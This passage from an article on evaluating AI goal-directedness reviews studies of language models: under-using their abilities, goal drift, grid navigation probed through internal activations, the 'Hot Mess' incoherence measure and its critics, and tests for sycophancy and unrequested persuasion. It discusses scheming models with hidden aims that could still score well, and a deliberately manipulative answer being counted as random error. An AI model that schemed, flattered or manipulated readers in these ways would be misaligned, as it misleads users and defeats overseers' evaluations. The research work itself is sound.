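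One of the paper's theorems shows that if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. A question-answering system affects the world only through its readers, so a tester who takes the question into account can look for steering in the readers' reactions instead of following events for years. The tester has to record these reactions fairly coarsely, such as whether a reader adopts the plan. If the record were so detailed that each possible answer produced its own reaction, the measure would again be maximal for any consistent system.

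The method also requires the tester to run other behaviours in the same environment, which is difficult when the environment is a population of readers, and the calculation may be intractable outside small problems.

### Separating ability from effort

A mouse that reaches the cheese only 60% of the time may care little about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

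$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}} .$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, the researchers tested the model on each part of the task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

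The tasks use a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Read the heights and state how to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height |
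| Plan and execute | Choose such a split and build it, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text interrupts some updates |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

Two blocks chosen at random from a set of five make a tower of 15 cm on average, while the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17.3 cm but its towers average 16.6 cm, it gains 1.6 cm over random choice out of the 2.3 cm it could have gained, so its goal-directedness is 1.6 / 2.3, or 0.70. A model that measured only well enough to average 16.6 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

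Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without taking any more.

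Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order mostly held when a tower collapsed and they could choose whether to rebuild it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not raise its score to 1.

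A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of motivation. One that had learned the rule "measure once, then build" would also score low on information gathering. Training may also have taught models to keep their outputs short, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such a background aim could compete with the one in the prompt. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, much like the wasp with its cricket, and counting measurements cannot distinguish this from diligence.

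The forum post *GDM paper* objects that the best models already score above 95%, so these tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. It adds that the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into parts, and that scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, would need a different kind of goal-directedness that involves reasoning about means. The last objection matters most here. The score is high when a model tries hard at the task it is given, which is what users of a question-answering system want, but a model with a hidden aim could also score 1.

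*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models keep to a goal under pressure to pursue others. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments). All the models drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as they became more prone to copying patterns from the growing text in their context. So a model can hold a goal for a long time and still gradually lose it to the simpler habit of continuing a pattern.

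### A language model finding its way

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) combined behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internals. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, had to move through grids to reach a goal square. It saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and chose one step at a time.

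When a language model navigated grids, the share of its steps on a shortest route fell from 97% on 7 × 7 grids to 79% on 15 × 15 grids, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. A model that relied on a rule such as "go right, then down" would have done worse on some of these versions, so the tested model's steps seem to depend on where the goal is.

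The researchers then added keys to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps led towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% without the key, a difference that could be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This looks like a heuristic competing with the instructed goal, as the learned preference for safe moves competed with look-ahead in the chess network.

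Arghal and colleagues tested what the model represented by training small classifiers on its internal activations from just before and just after it reasoned about a step. Using the activations from before reasoning, a classifier correctly identified the contents of about three-quarters of the squares. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average but often missed walls. With the activations from after reasoning, the share of squares identified correctly fell to about 60%.

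Information about upcoming steps changed differently. A second kind of classifier predicted the model's next step correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Predicting an exact sequence of five steps worked better using the numbers from before reasoning, but succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning therefore seems to turn a rough picture of the grid and route into a decision about the next step.

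The decoded maps might also explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the map that the classifier decoded, so the model may have been pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture of the grid. The evidence for this is modest, because some of these matches would happen by chance with only four directions to choose from, and the real grid accounted for the model's steps slightly better overall than the decoded map did. When the researchers replaced the model's internal numbers with those from an altered grid, its choices changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once. The map can therefore be decoded, but nobody has shown that the model uses it to choose its steps.

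### Consistent errors and random errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test for this by running a model many times on the same question and splitting its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i} .$$

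Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The sums are over all questions $i$. Incoherence is 0 when all the errors are consistent and 1 when they are all random.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. The table uses squared error, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues report. Their main version uses logarithms and gives qualitatively similar results.

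| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, C half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D at random | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| A 98% of the time, C 2% of the time | 0.0008 | 0.0392 | 98% |

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models hard science questions, general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 tries at each. Incoherence rose on every kind of task as the reasoning got longer or the models took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the tries at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

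Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger ones made fewer errors of every kind. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but slightly more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In transformers trained to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so larger networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

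A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most models. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, because averaging divides variance by the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged. In the table's third row, averaging 16 answers would cut incoherence from 67% to 11%. A wrapper loop that combines many answers can therefore turn an erratic model into a system that behaves consistently, including in the mistakes it still makes.

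Hägele and colleagues concluded from these results in a blog post that as tasks get harder, failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, this would support the hopeful view of question-answering systems, but critics dispute that the measurements justify the forecast.

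*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which RobertM published on LessWrong in February 2026, argues that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. By that definition, a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias is almost completely incoherent, even though it is almost perfectly reliable, and a rock is coherent. The essay also objects that the paper basically assumes models don't deceive on purpose.

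Suppose C in the table's last row is an answer that manipulates the reader, and the model gives it deliberately once in 50 times. The measure would attribute 98% of the error to randomness. If a model is wrong on a question with probability $q$, always in the same way, its incoherence on that question is $1 - q$, so incoherence rises as the model improves. A model that always answers C, on the other hand, may just be repeating a common misconception. The share of error that is consistent is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has a goal.

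*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on the particular models. One possibility is that small random errors add up over a long process unless something corrects them, as Hägele and colleagues themselves observe. This would happen whatever the purpose of the process. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the trend but argues that it combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

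Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where such a gap exists, they worry that it will come to dominate the errors as models improve, because more capable models will pursue the mistaken target more accurately. Ratings that favour agreement create this kind of gap, so the finding that errors become more random with longer reasoning gives little reassurance about sycophancy in models trained on those ratings.

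### What the observer contributes

Somebody has to choose a goal before any of these measurements can test for it. Rajcic and Søgaard argued in August 2025 that the resulting number describes how well the observer's model fits the system, and is not a property of the system alone. They say it is hard to decide which cheese a mouse wants, and that interaction adds another problem. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away might be bluffing or might have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Each mouse's choice depends on its model of the other, and the calculations quickly become intractable. A question-answering system and its user could be in a similar position, since a user who expects flattery will discount it.

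Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system solves the problem of identifying its goals, because two networks can pursue the same goal with very different weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They also cite an experiment in which mice encoded their progress through a task without needing to represent the goal itself.

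One reply from researchers who measure goals is to accept that the description is a choice and to make that choice openly. The speed of a train depends on what an observer measures it against, but two observers who both measure it against the ground get the same figure. Likewise, two testers who agree on the decisions, the outcome and the range of situations will compute the same score for the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

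A second reply is to intervene, because goals that explain behaviour equally well in one setting may predict different behaviour in another. Blocking a road can show whether a navigator is following a stored route or searching for one, and spoiling a food pellet can show whether an animal is pursuing the food or acting from habit. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. Interventions can't rule out every rival description, but they can distinguish between those that matter to a developer, such as "wants to be accurate" and "wants to be agreed with".

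A third reply, about the failed classifier, is that reading a goal from raw weights is much harder than reading a network's activity while it responds to known inputs. Arghal and colleagues extracted a good deal of information about locations and upcoming steps from such activity. Whether anything in the model represents wanting to reach the goal is still open, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

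Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to simulate systems in realistic settings and observe how patterns such as persistence develop. This avoids naming a hidden goal, but someone still has to decide what counts as persistence. They also concede that the way people use AI may come to differ from what the simulations assume.

### Testing a system that only answers

Most of these experiments use agents that act repeatedly in a simulated world. A question-answering system may make only one decision before a person intervenes, so each conversation provides little evidence about whether it is pursuing a goal. A yes-or-no answer can contribute at most 0.69 nats, and a tester would need many conversations to tell whether the system is steering toward an outcome or reaching it by accident.

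Two of the tests resemble plain question answering. In the cognitive-effort task, the model reads the block heights and states an arrangement, and several models used their abilities fully. Much of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses ordinary multiple-choice questions. These tests show that a model can apply its abilities to a question and that its mistakes vary. They measure how well a model pursues the right answer, but they don't examine how its answers affect the reader.

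The maximum-entropy measure could help test whether a sycophantic assistant is better described as seeking approval or accuracy. Suppose users ask an assistant yes-or-no questions and say which answer they believe. They are right 60% of the time. The assistant always agrees when they are right and agrees 70% of the time when they are wrong, so it agrees with 88% of users and gives 72% correct answers. If agreement pleases users, the assistant scores 0.33 nats for seeking approval and 0.10 for seeking accuracy, so approval is the better description. If the test included only questions on which users were right, both scores would be 0.69, so the test needs questions on which the two goals conflict.

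The method of Everitt and colleagues could serve the same purpose if testers replaced the assigned task with an outcome that nobody asked for. A tester would first measure how much a model changes people's opinions when instructed to, and then how much it changes them when answering neutral questions on the same topics. If, compared with a conversation about something else, the model moved opinion by 12 points when instructed and by 1 point otherwise, it would be using about 8% of its persuasive ability without being asked. The persuasion experiments provided the first measurement for several models, but their instructions ruled out the second.

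Even if a system scored high on either test, a tester wouldn't know how it would react to an obstacle. To find out, the tester would have to block the system's usual tactic, as with the booking model. For instance, the tester could have users say at the start that they want someone to prove them wrong.
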